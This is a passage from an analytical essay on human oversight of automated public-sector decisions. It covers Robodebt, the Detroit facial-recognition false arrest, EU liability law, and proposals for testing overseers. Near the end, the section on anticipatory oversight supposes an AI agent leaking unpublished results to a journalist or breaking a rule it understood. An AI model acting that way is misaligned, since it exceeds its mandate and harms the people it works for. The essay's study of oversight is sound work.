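For this to work, the office must record why officials reverse refusals, combine those records and give someone the authority to act on them. Otherwise a scheme can continue despite the concerns of frontline staff, as Robodebt did. The Royal Commission recommended that the agency consult these staff when it designs new programmes and set up constructive ways for managers to respond to their feedback.

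Overseers can also report only on the cases they see. The officials in the Dutch tax authority could have reported that many flagged parents had foreign names, which might have prompted an investigation. But establishing discrimination would also have required examining the applications that the model did not flag. So overseers can report a suspected pattern, but an analyst with access to all the cases has to confirm it.

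Someone must also be willing to change the policy. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who ruled against debts based on averaged income as a tribunal member, examines Australia's reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He finds that they better protect individual rights and include some promising but untested ways to deal with systemic harm, but thinks they do little about the more powerful structural causes. If a government mainly wants to recover as much money as possible, a better reporting channel will not by itself lead it to recover less.

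### Does oversight displace attention?

To establish the legitimation claim, critics would have to show that people ask fewer questions about a system because a human will oversee it. Koulu's study of policy texts cannot show this because, as she states, it assumes that a focus on human operators hides other people from view. Green relies mainly on policy documents and examples such as *Loomis*. He also found that policy documents that cite research on how people work with algorithms usually express reservations about human oversight, which suggests that some policymakers were not entirely reassured by it.

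Famous failures are a poor guide to how often oversight draws attention away from substantive harm. Engstrom complains that critics keep citing the same worst cases, and wants research on a wider range of government systems. Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are well known because they went so badly, and they cannot show how many councils dropped a bad system after a proper inquiry, or approved one because an official would check its output.

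Researchers could test the legitimation claim more directly by giving councillors the same description of flawed benefits software, telling only half of them that a person will review its decisions, and recording who asks for error rates and who votes to buy it. They could also compare how thoroughly agencies test systems with and without overseers. If the promise of review made no difference, the claim would look much weaker, though the limits of timing and scale would remain.

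In some laws, however, oversight displaces substantive protection even when no one is distracted. The measures against errors and discrimination that SCHUFA requires of national laws apply only to solely automated decisions, so they do not apply if an official takes a real part in each one. Other rules against discrimination and inaccurate data still protect the claimant, but the city now has a legal reason to spend its money on reviewers instead of the measures Article 22 would otherwise have required. The AI Act avoids this substitution for the high-risk systems it covers, because its duties on data and accuracy apply whether or not a human makes the final decision.

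## Who is held to account when oversight fails

Suppose the housing claimant proves that the benefits office should have paid her. By then she has lost her flat, and she wants to know why the office refused her, whose fault it was and who will pay for the damage. "Accountability" can refer to any of these:

- *Answerability* means having to explain a decision.
- *Blame* means that a manager, a court or the public holds someone to be at fault for it.
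- *Liability* means a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty.

The official who signed the refusal may be able to explain it even if she lacked the power, information or time that would make it fair to blame her. Legislators and courts decide who is liable, and they can hold someone liable who did nothing wrong, such as a bus company whose driver causes an accident.

When the office names an overseer, the claimant has someone to ask. But other people chose the software, its data and the overseer's workload. If inquiries end with the overseer, the office has only formal accountability, meaning it can point to a named person or a completed record, whether or not that person controlled the outcome.

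### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that a human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the automated system involved. She named this after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs blame in a similar way, but this protects the technology.

Her first case is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks to avoid shutting down the reactor.

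In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced them on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

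Elish traces this partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure can only be the pilot's by that standard.

Elish's most recent case is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a self-driving car that Uber was testing. Uber's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Elish wrote before the case ended. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they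 write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way.

None of these operators was blameless. Elish accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the safety driver had allegedly been watching a video. Her argument is about how much blame they should bear. It concerns public perceptions, mostly American, rather than legal liability, and three famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents.

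### A false match in Detroit

Green makes a similar argument about government. He contends that oversight policies move responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff, and make flawed tools such as the risk score in *Loomis* look acceptable. Leaders and vendors can take the credit when a system works and blame whoever was supposed to be checking it when it fails. Green thinks this would be harmful even if overseers were good at catching mistakes, because leaders would still be less accountable for their own choices.

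His main example is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit. In January 2020, police held Williams for about 30 hours for a theft he had not committed, that of five watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Detroit police had sent a blurred image from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition software searched nearly 50 million photographs. According to CBS News' *Police departments adopting facial recognition tech amid allegations of wrongful arrests*, an old driving licence photo of Williams came ninth among 243 possible matches.

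Several people then had a chance to stop the case. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which sets out Williams's side of the lawsuit, and the CBS report describe these steps:

1. A State Police analyst sent the match to Detroit, with a warning in capitals that it was not a positive identification.
2. A Detroit detective put Williams's photo in a line-up without checking where he had been during the theft.
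3. A security contractor picked him out. She had only watched the video, and police had told her about the match.
4. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request for a warrant.
5. The prosecutor's office authorised the request.
6. A magistrate issued the warrant, without knowing that the contractor had not witnessed the theft.

So there were many humans in the loop. ITPro's *Rank One Computing to address misuse of its facial recognition technology* reports that the county prosecutor later apologised, but that she too pointed to the police investigation.

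Quartz's *The unknown firms whose facial recognition led to a false arrest* identified DataWorks Plus as the seller of the software and NEC and Rank One Computing as the suppliers of its algorithms. Green reports that representatives of all three companies blamed the people who had used it. The journalist Kashmir Hill, quoted in FlowingData's *Algorithm leads to arrest of the wrong person* (2020), described the usual defence, that a match is "only supposed to be a clue in the case, not a smoking gun". That is a sensible rule for detectives, but a company that sells facial recognition software should know how accurate its matches are. DataWorks did not formally measure its systems' accuracy or bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

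iNFOnews' *Detroit says ‘shoddy’ work led to arrest tied to technology* reported that Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said the arrest "had nothing to do with the technology". He later told CBS that the cause was "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He was right that better police work could have prevented the arrest. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and a third investigator eventually noticed the problems and alerted prosecutors.

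Other statements by Craig implicate his own department's leadership. The complaint quotes him as saying that the technology, used by itself, would misidentify people 96% of the time. If so, accuracy depended almost entirely on his officers. The complaint alleges that the department had no policy on facial recognition when it requested the search and never trained the detective to judge the results. Craig also said he was convinced that a stricter policy, which the department adopted in September 2019, would have prevented the arrest.

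According to CBS, the department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post. ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of James Craig* (2023) also lists as an exhibit a reprimand for the investigator who submitted the image. Craig, who reviewed new policies before a civilian board approved them, remained chief until he retired in 2021.

Green holds Craig and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use a poorly tested technology in a largely Black city even though researchers had found such software less accurate on Black faces. He describes the system as Detroit's own, although the match came from the State Police. But Detroit had used its own DataWorks system since 2017, and the police had introduced facial recognition without public hearings, according to the Detroit Metro Times. The city's leaders were therefore more responsible for letting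 detectives act on such matches without rules or training than for this match itself.

In April 2021 Williams sued the city, the detective and the police chief, but not the vendors or the State Police. He sued the chief only as the holder of the office. American civil rights law does not make a city automatically liable for what its officers do, so Williams had to argue that Detroit's own policies and lack of training had caused the arrest. The case therefore had to cover decisions made above the detective.

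According to the complaint, the city's lawyer said in 2020 that the city would concede liability. By the time of the CBS report, however, the city denied legal responsibility and hoped to settle. It settled in June 2024, so no court decided who was liable. The ACLU, which represented Williams, sets out the terms in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Detroit police now need independent and reliable evidence before they arrest anyone whom facial recognition has picked out. They must also receive training, and the agreement provides for an audit of every case since 2017 in which the department used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The city council approved paying Williams $300,000, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, according to MIRS News' *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

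The case supports Green's claim about blame, since the department punished officers and defended the technology. It does not show that liability also shifted to the officers, because the city paid the settlement. The claim against the city also led to an audit and to rules that a court can enforce, which disciplining a detective could not have done. A year before the settlement, the next chief had again blamed a wrongful arrest on investigative lapses rather than faulty facial recognition, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023).

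### Who is liable under EU law

EU law places most duties and liability on organisations.

| Law | Who can be liable | For what | Does it cover an employee who acts as overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Providers, deployers and certain other businesses | Fines for breaking the Act's rules | No |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers, and some others in the supply chain | Compensation for certain harms from defective products | No |
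| GDPR | Organisations that control or process personal data | Fines, and compensation for damage | Not while she follows her employer's instructions |
| National negligence law | Whoever was at fault, and usually their employer | Compensation | Possibly |

The AI Act requires deployers to choose and support overseers. An employee is not a deployer, although a doctor who practises alone could be both deployer and overseer. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is more. But member states decide how far these fines apply to public bodies, so a benefits office may face none. The Act also gives the claimant no right to compensation.

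In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make compensation easier to obtain. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused a system's output. The preamble excluded cases in which software only advised a human who then acted, because a claimant could trace that harm to the human. A benefits office could therefore have tried to avoid the new rules by having an official sign each refusal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which left claimants to rely on other laws.

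The revised Product Liability Directive, which EU member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, applies to products placed on the market after that date. It expressly covers software, and it makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they were not at fault. If a defective diagnostic system and a careless physician together injure a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the physician, although national law may let it recover a share from the physician or the hospital afterwards.

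This rule makes it harder to use the overseer as a crumple zone, but only for some kinds of harm. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the housing claimant's unpaid benefit, or discrimination on its own.

She might do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation if an organisation breaks the regulation and causes them damage. In *GP v juris* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not escape this liability merely by blaming someone who worked under its authority.

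None of the three EU laws makes an employed overseer personally liable. National negligence law can, and some scholars want to adapt it to human oversight, but the employer usually has to pay as well or instead. In Germany, for example, the constitution makes the public body primarily liable for an official's breach of duty. The body can recover the money from the official only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

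Liability is harder to divide when a person and a system exchange information many times before a decision. Chiodo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which these exchanges make it clearer how the decision came about but harder to tell whose contribution caused the harm. They suggest learning from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had made a worker ill, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Within months, Parliament changed this for mesothelioma so that victims could claim the full amount from any responsible employer. Parliament's rule would suit the housing claimant better, because she could claim the full amount from the office, which could then pursue the software company.

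### What organisations gain from an overseer

Organisations may value an overseer who does not improve decisions, even if they usually have to pay anyway. Goldenfein explains this by treating oversight as a management tool that helps them balance complying with regulations, working efficiently, and distributing accountability and liability.

Goldenfein distinguishes three legal forms of oversight and criticises research that treats them as one. The overseer may be a final decision-maker, a system operator or a "supply chain input". The official who signs refusals is an example of the first, and Uber's safety driver seems to be an example of the second. The third presumably includes reviewers whose work an organisation buys from a contractor. The contract could then require the contractor to cover the cost of mistakes, which an office could hardly ask of its own junior staff.

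This account can explain why oversight survives when it produces poor results. But researchers would need evidence of managers' reasons, such as contracts or internal legal advice, to show that they choose a particular arrangement in order to shift blame or liability. A manager might instead assign an overseer simply because the AI Act will require one.

Organisations can also benefit from how they describe their overseers. Wilson, Swana and colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase "human in the loop" can make a system sound safe without revealing what the human does. They compare loose use of the phrase to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

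Part of the problem is that "loop" has two meanings. In control engineering, a loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person in the loop can change what the machine does next. But when colleagues keep someone "in the loop", they only give her information and don't usually expect her to act on it. A benefits office could use the phrase for an official who gets a list of the previous night's refusals, while claimants assume that she can change them.

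Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. A statement by police in Fargo, North Dakota, shows why. Facial recognition had led them to a Tennessee woman, who spent about six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The department said it had "conducted additional investigative steps independent of AI", according to The Daily Record (2026). Readers cannot tell from that phrase alone whether those steps could have cleared her.

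*Humanwashing* also notes that the exclusion in the proposed AI Liability Directive gave companies a reason to say that a human was in the loop. It makes a similar point about the GDPR but overstates it, because people's right to access their personal data applies whether or not a human takes part in a decision. The paper is a short argument about language and does not measure how often organisations mislead people in this way.

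### The case for a named overseer

People wronged by a system may be worse off if they have no named person to question. Williams was able to expose the mistake in his case when two detectives interviewed him. He held the image from the shop next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in it. He recalled one of them saying, "I guess the computer got it wrong." But they told him they had no authority to release him, and he spent about eight more hours in custody, according to the complaint.

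Accountability may also make overseers more careful. Jauhiainen's bachelor's thesis, *Effective human oversight in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reviews earlier research and concludes that accountability improves people's performance and how they process information. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, provides more direct evidence from an experiment in which students carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias than the others.

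The result depended on what the students were held accountable for, which matters in an office that judges officials by how many files they finish. An official also has a reason to let refusals stand if her manager reprimands her for paying ineligible people but never finds out about the eligible people she turns away. If the office wants her to take more care over claims like the redundancy one, it has to hold her accountable for wrongful refusals as well as wrongful payments.

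## How law could require oversight that works

An office can hold officials accountable for wrongful refusals only if it finds out which refusals are wrong, and existing laws on human oversight rarely require it to find out. Several scholars have proposed rules that would make authorities prove that overseers help, or that would rely less on overseers. Koulu's criticism suggests judging these proposals by whether they set a substantive standard or only add another procedure. An office that keeps refusing eligible people breaks a substantive standard, but it may be able to follow an added procedure and still refuse them.

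### The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

American courts already have a test that takes account of what a safeguard achieves, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought he was no longer disabled, and let him reply in writing. The government then stopped his benefits. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first, as the Court had held for welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

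The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of an additional or substitute safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would take.

The Court thought Eldridge had less at stake than a welfare recipient because disability benefits did not depend on poverty and he would receive back pay if he won later. Disability decisions usually relied on written medical reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Hearings would also cost money that the government might otherwise spend on people who qualified.

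Suppose a court had to decide whether an official at the benefits office must review every automated refusal. The private interest is strong, because people who claim housing support have little money and back payments do not restore a lost flat. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that even Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the payments stopped.

The probable value of the review depends on what the official can see and do. If she has only an income total and two buttons, the value is close to zero. If she also has the payslips, she might correct 90 of the 200 wrongful refusals in a batch of 1,000. At €15 a file, the reviews would cost €15,000, or about €167 for each family she helps. If better software made only ten wrongful refusals in 1,000 and she caught the same proportion, each correction would cost more than €3,000. The court could reasonably require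 the review at €167 per correction but not at more than €3,000.

A court can also use the test to compare safeguards. The Court was reassured that the agency had given Eldridge its reasons and a summary of the evidence before it stopped his benefits. The benefits office could similarly write to the housing claimant before it refuses her, give the income figure and its source, and ask whether anything is wrong. She knows about the redundancy payment and the official does not, so a letter might help her more than a review would, and cost less.

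But the test has weaknesses as a way to secure effective oversight. The Court held that the risk of error should reflect "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The benefits software's average risk of wrongly refusing an eligible person was only 2.9%, which may not seem to justify much oversight. For people who had recently lost their jobs, however, the risk was 20%. A court could consider that group separately, but only if somebody first noticed the pattern.

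The Court was also wary of statistics. The share of decisions in the disability programme that officials later reversed was 58.6%, 12.2% or 3.3%, depending on which decisions were counted. The highest figure covered only people who had already asked for reconsideration and then appealed, and the lowest covered all denials but left out reversals at the reconsideration stage. None of the figures included people who wrongly lost their benefits and never complained. The Court did not ask for a better measure. It gave "substantial weight" to administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures were fair, so an agency that sincerely believed in its reviewers might win without testing them.

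### Green's institutional oversight

Green would reverse that presumption. Most research finds that people oversee algorithms badly, so he thinks lawmakers should assume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves that it does. Under his proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to complete two stages before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

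Under Green's proposal, an agency would first write a report justifying its use of the algorithm. Some uses cross "red lines", and no evidence could justify them. For the rest, whether the algorithm is justified depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed tests of accuracy and fairness for the specific task, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The COMPAS scores in *Loomis* would have met neither condition, because the method was secret and nobody had validated it in Wisconsin.

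| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Adding up three months of income needs little discretion, so well-tested software could do it largely by itself. Green thinks too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. His scheme could therefore lead a benefits office to employ fewer overseers. Deciding whether a family's circumstances justify an exception to the income limit needs much more discretion, so he would keep people in charge of it.

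If officials and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also test the combination. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on members of the public, followed by laboratory experiments with the officials who would do the job. The agency could adopt the system only if the results suggested that officials could oversee it and would make better decisions with it. The agency would then keep monitoring the officials, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

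In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the report and could reject it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open council meeting and obtain the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he suggests adapting notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and explains how the final regulation responds to them.

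*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to AI in public benefits, recommends giving current recipients a real say in whether an agency adopts a system and in its design and oversight. Their involvement matters because most councillors have never claimed housing support, and few people who have will read a technical report. The guide also recommends, as Green does, that agencies ask whether an algorithm is appropriate before they plan how people will oversee it.

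Green's scheme is itself largely procedural. Its red lines and its condition that the algorithm must improve decisions are substantive, but what counts as an improvement depends on the context, and he sets no limit on errors. A council that cared most about saving money could approve the software even after reading in the report that it wrongly refuses one eligible claimant in ten.

### Bagley's objection to more procedure

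Bagley (2019), in *The Procedure Fetish*, argues that strict procedures largely fail to make government agencies legitimate or protect them from special interests, though American administrative lawyers often assume they do. Procedures slow agencies down and give opponents grounds to sue, so they tend to favour whoever benefits from the status quo. His example is a Republican bill that would have added oral hearings, cost-benefit analysis and more judicial review to the making of important regulations. Critics on the left complained that the bill would paralyse agencies, but few asked whether existing procedures were already doing so.

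Green's two stages could cause the same problem. Suppose officials working by hand wrongly refuse 600 of 10,000 eligible applicants a year, and new software would wrongly refuse 300. If the experiments, the report and the council's approval take a year, 300 more people go without support than if the city had introduced the software at once. Green would keep human decision-making as the default in doubtful cases, without requiring a report to justify the officials' mistakes. That default protects claimants only if officials decide better than the software.

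Bagley is mainly concerned with agencies that regulate businesses, where extra procedure tends to protect the businesses. A benefits office that automates refusals, by contrast, uses its power against people who can rarely afford to sue, so a procedure that slows it down may help those with the least power. This is consistent with his view that no procedure is neutral. He does not want to abolish procedures. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, quotes his description of choosing them as an "optimization problem", in which lawmakers look for the procedures that best balance efficiency, legal rights and public accountability.

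Green's best reply is that a procedure can force public bodies to disclose substantive evidence. If the city must publish how many eligible people the software refused in a trial, someone has to run the trial and count them. Tenants' groups can then object to a number instead of a general promise of accuracy. In Australia, a duty to publish the legal basis for Robodebt would have forced officials either to reveal that the scheme conflicted with social security law or to mislead the public in writing.

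How well this reply works depends on how the duty is worded. An office can meet a duty to "consider accuracy" by copying a paragraph from the vendor's brochure. A duty to report the results of a specified test, run by someone who works for neither the office nor the vendor, would be harder to evade, particularly if the office could not use the software until it passed.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

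Such a test is possible for overseers too. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and measure how often they notice and correct bad outputs.

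One way to test whether oversight works is to plant errors. Airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could add invented claims to an official's queue, some wrongly refused and some correctly refused. It needs both kinds because an official who reversed every refusal would catch every planted error.

A test with 100 invented claims should separate Reviewer A, who reversed a tenth of refusals at random, from Reviewer B, who caught 45% of the wrongful ones and rarely reversed a correct one:

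| Expected result | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals caught, out of 50 | 5 | 22 or 23 |
| Correct refusals reversed, out of 50 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

The test has to resemble the job. Officials will probably look harder in a special session where half the claims are wrong, so the office should scatter the invented claims through several months of normal work. The planted errors must also be as hard to spot as real ones, because an official who catches every misspelt name may still miss a redundancy payment. Fifty planted errors allow only a rough estimate, which puts Reviewer B's true catch rate between about 31% and 59%.

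*How to Test for Compliance* warns that such studies need staff trained in psychology or a related field, that results from one workplace may not apply to another, and that organisations might have to repeat the studies when the software or the staff change. It suggests combining the two approaches, for instance by using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. Some failures are also hard to plant because there may be no agreed answer for an overseer to find. The office knows which invented claimant is below the income limit, but people disagree about what makes a set of decisions fair.

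The paper does not propose a pass mark. A legislature could add one, but a pass mark for overseers alone would be the wrong standard, because the share of refusals left wrong also depends on the software. If the software gets a share *e* of its refusals wrong and officials catch a share *c* of those, then *e* × (1 − *c*) of the refusals remain wrong after review. Software that is wrong in 20% of its refusals, with officials who catch 45% of the mistakes, leaves 11% wrong. Software that is wrong in 1% of its refusals leaves only 1% wrong even with no overseers to test, which is much better for claimants.

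### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how institutions can guard against both. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies because democracies are built on suspicion of those in power. Elections, courts and limited terms of office are all safeguards in case officials misbehave.

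Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who review it later, such as auditors and appeal bodies. He derives six principles: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, accountability that people can enforce in court, and transparency. Under the principle of justification, an authority should test whether its overseers do the job, as Green also proposes. Periodical mandates would make an organisation change its auditors from time to time, so that auditors have less reason to please their client, but new auditors take time to learn how a system works.

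The AI Act requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. Laux thinks two is almost always too few to improve a group's judgment, and would add a third. If three officials each judge 90% of cases correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right about 97% of the time. But officials who look at the same screen tend to make the same mistakes. If all three saw only the total from the tax records, they would all miss the housing claimant's redundancy payment and approve the refusal.

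An organisation could follow most of Laux's six principles on paper, for example by rotating its auditors every three years but having them check only that the log is complete. The principles cover who should check whom but leave open how many mistakes are too many. Deaths and injuries are uncontroversial measures of safety, but Laux is cautious about contested matters such as fairness, where he warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty.

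### Quality management

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Hanne Hirvonen and Frida Westerling propose making quality management mandatory. Their proposal draws on Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and monitoring after a system goes into use.

In a benefits office, quality management would mean looking for the causes of mistakes across many files. Each month, a caseworker could take 100 randomly chosen refusals and decide them again from the payslips. If a fifth of all refusals were wrong, she could estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points. She would probably also find that several mistakes had the same cause, such as the way the software treats redundancy payments. The provider could then change the software, and she could use the next month's sample to check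 whether the change had worked.

However, Article 17 applies to the software's provider, not to an office that only uses the software. A benefits office can therefore comply with the Act without a routine of this kind, although it must monitor the system and report risks. Quality management also improves results only if someone has defined quality. An office that measures quality by how quickly it closes files could meet its own standard by refusing people in under a minute. Even good quality management would help the housing claimant only if her file were in the sample or if the office reopened old refusals after finding the fault.

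### What European standards require

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but does not explain how a provider should prove this. The harmonised standard meant to settle the question is still in development, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment from organisations until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from Germany's standards body, DIN. The draft addresses several problems that researchers have found. The contents list published by DIN includes clauses on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on systems that act too fast for anyone to intervene. It also separates "awareness of automation bias" from "testing for automation bias", going beyond the wording of Article 14, which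 mentions only awareness.

The standard will be partly substantive if such a test requires a provider to show that overseers catch a stated share of planted errors, but if the provider need only record that it carried out a test, an auditor could mark the requirement as met whatever the result. DIN explains that the standard is also aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore do little to stop a benefits office from giving each official several hundred files a day, even though the draft has a section on measures for deployers to carry out.

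SIST's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the new quality management standard, explains that a system conforming to a standard is presumed to comply with the Act only if the EU has cited that standard in its Official Journal. The people who write the oversight standard will therefore have much influence over what "effective" means in practice. They work with less public scrutiny than Green would want. *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, notes that drafting is confidential, although a public enquiry comes before adoption. A copy of the oversight draft costs at least €105.20.

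The hurry to finish may weaken scrutiny further. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that receive a positive response at the enquiry stage and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, objections made in September 2026 that its tests are too weak will come too late to change the first edition.

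### A negligence standard

Courts could also develop a standard for oversight case by case. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* starts from the American judge Learned Hand's formula. Under this formula, a person is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

A court applying the formula to oversight should count only the harm that the overseer would prevent. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a family €2,000, a review costs €15, the software is wrong 20% of the time and officials catch 45% of its mistakes. Each review then prevents an average of €180 in harm, so an office that skips it is negligent. If the software is wrong only 1% of the time, a review prevents €9 in harm and the office can reasonably skip it. On this reading, the formula is a substantive standard,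 and hiring an official who never catches a mistake would not count as a worthwhile precaution because she prevents no harm.

Htin thinks it breaks down for some AI systems. If a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, doctors cannot check its results however hard they try. The burden is then effectively infinite, and the hospital is never negligent. Htin proposes replacing the vague burden with specific duties. Deployers would have to design the overseer's job around human abilities and train staff for failures as well as normal use. A hospital, for example, would run simulations in which the diagnostic software is wrong. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. Deployers and developers would both report failures to a central database, which would help courts estimate how likely harm is.

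When a system caused unexplained harm, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. That would help victims who cannot work out what went wrong inside the software, but it would also give developers a safe harbour that they could qualify for by producing documents. Htin would accept adherence to any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and he cites a Texas law that already offers a defence of this kind. Courts would then often decide cases by whether the paperwork was complete, even though the test starts from how much harm a precaution prevents.

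The housing claimant can also sue in negligence only after the harm has occurred, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Negligence better suits a patient with an undetected tumour, whose harm is physical.

### Anticipatory oversight of AI agents

None of these proposals deals fully with AI agents, which may take thousands of small steps before anyone looks at the result. Baum, Kiener and colleagues, including Laux, argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that people should do more of the oversight before the agent acts. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. She gains little from the agent if she approves every email, but if she looks only at monthly patterns, she may find out too late that it has sent unpublished results to a journalist.

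They propose that she write a "normative agenda", which sets out rules, constraints and values for the agent, including when it must stop and ask her. The agent works within this agenda, though she can still intervene. Afterwards she inspects its logs and its justifications for what it did, and revises the agenda.

The agenda for an agent that processes benefits claims overnight might forbid it to refuse anyone whose income rose sharply in a single month, and require it to pass those claims to a caseworker. A caseworker would then receive the housing claimant's file before any letter went out. The agenda might also require the agent to stop if refusals rose well above their usual level. These rules address the complaint that overseers get involved only after the important choices have been made, because writing the agenda is one of those choices.

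Baum and colleagues identify four places where the arrangement can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the benefits office, the managers might never think of redundancy payments, or might describe them in terms that the agent misreads. The agent might understand the rule and still break it. Or the official who inspects the logs might overlook the resulting refusals. A different person or organisation should answer for each failure. Baum and colleagues also hold that whoever sets the agenda owes the people affected an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions.

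The paper is philosophical and does not test whether people write good agendas. It leaves the agenda's content to the person in charge of the agent. A city could instruct its agent to "treat all claimants fairly and escalate difficult cases", file that instruction as its agenda and learn nothing about how many people it wrongly refused. A statute could prevent this by setting part of the agenda, for example by listing the kinds of claim that an agent may never refuse without involving a caseworker.

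### Bans and limits on errors

If a use would be wrong even with good supervision, a ban is simpler than any of these schemes. Green supports banning police use of facial recognition because he thinks a more accurate system would still expand surveillance and violate civil liberties. He adds that better oversight could make matters worse, because a system that appeared to have good quality control would be harder to argue against.

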